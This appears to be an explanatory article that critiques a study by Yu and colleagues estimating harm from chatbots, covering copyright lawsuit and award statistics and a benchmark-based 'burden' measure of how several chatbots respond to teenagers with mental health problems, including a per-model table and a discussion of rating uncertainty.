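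The 0.2 percent comes from dividing the 3,944 copyright lawsuits filed in US federal courts in a year by about two million takedown notices. Copyright owners send these notices when they find their work online, but they can't normally see what a chatbot writes to a user in private, so the true share of violations that reach a court is probably lower.

The $31,591 award figure is the average of 202 awards on a logarithmic scale, which describes a typical award but understates the expected cost. For two awards of $1,000 and $1 million, the logarithmic average is about $31,600, but a company that paid both would have paid an average of $500,500 per case. If the awards follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as Yu and colleagues' cutpoints suggest, their ordinary average is about $400,000. Using that average and leaving the rest of the calculation unchanged raises the yearly estimate from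 $14,000 to about $175,000.

Incident records could help check such an estimate. By this estimate, a hundred companies of this size would together face about 43 lawsuits a year. If a search of court records found only one or two, at least one of the factors would have to be far too high.

### The same failure rate with 14 times the burden

For their most detailed example, Yu and colleagues built a benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. The teenagers' messages are direct, indirect or part of a role-play, and some conversations have several turns. A language model rates the replies on five skills from a framework for therapists, such as building trust and responding to what the person needs.

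Each scenario has a severity level from a clinical assessment tool. With help from experts, the researchers gave the four levels weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. A poor reply at the highest level therefore counts ten times as much as an equally poor one at the second-lowest. They then estimate exposure and burden for each chatbot:

exposure = teenage users × conversations per month × platform share × prevalence of the problem

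burden = exposure × average of (severity × shortfall in the reply)

The number of users is 5.4 million, an estimate of how many American teenagers have sought mental health advice from generative AI. The number of conversations per month is an assumption. Prevalence comes from a national survey of young people, so the formula uses the share of teenagers with a problem to estimate the share of conversations about it. The results below are for suicide attempts that caused an injury.

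| Model | Platform share | Replies below standard | Interactions per month | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 12.5% | 46,200 | 15,900 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 10% | 9.7% | 14,000 | 7,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 12.5% | 2,300 | 1,200 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 fell below the standard equally often, but the estimated burden for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times as large, mainly because ChatGPT's platform share is about 20 times Claude's. GPT-5.6 Sol's replies fell short by less when weighted by severity, so with equal platform shares its burden would be about 30 percent lower than Claude's.

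The burden is therefore useful to a regulator deciding which product to examine first, since an improvement to ChatGPT would reach far more teenagers. A parent choosing between the two chatbots should ignore platform size and compare how they behave in a single conversation.

The number of interactions given for Gemini implies a platform share of about 20 percent, twice the printed figure, so its burden may be about twice as high as it should be.

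The ratings are also uncertain. The model judge gave exactly the same rating as an expert on 23 of 30 sampled items (77 percent). Because the sample is so small, the 95 percent interval runs from about 59 to 88 percent. Most of the disagreements arose when the expert saw a meaning that the words didn't state, which is a particular weakness in a benchmark where some teenagers only hint at what is wrong. Yu and colleagues say the burden can help set priorities, but it doesn't estimate how many teenagers were harmed.
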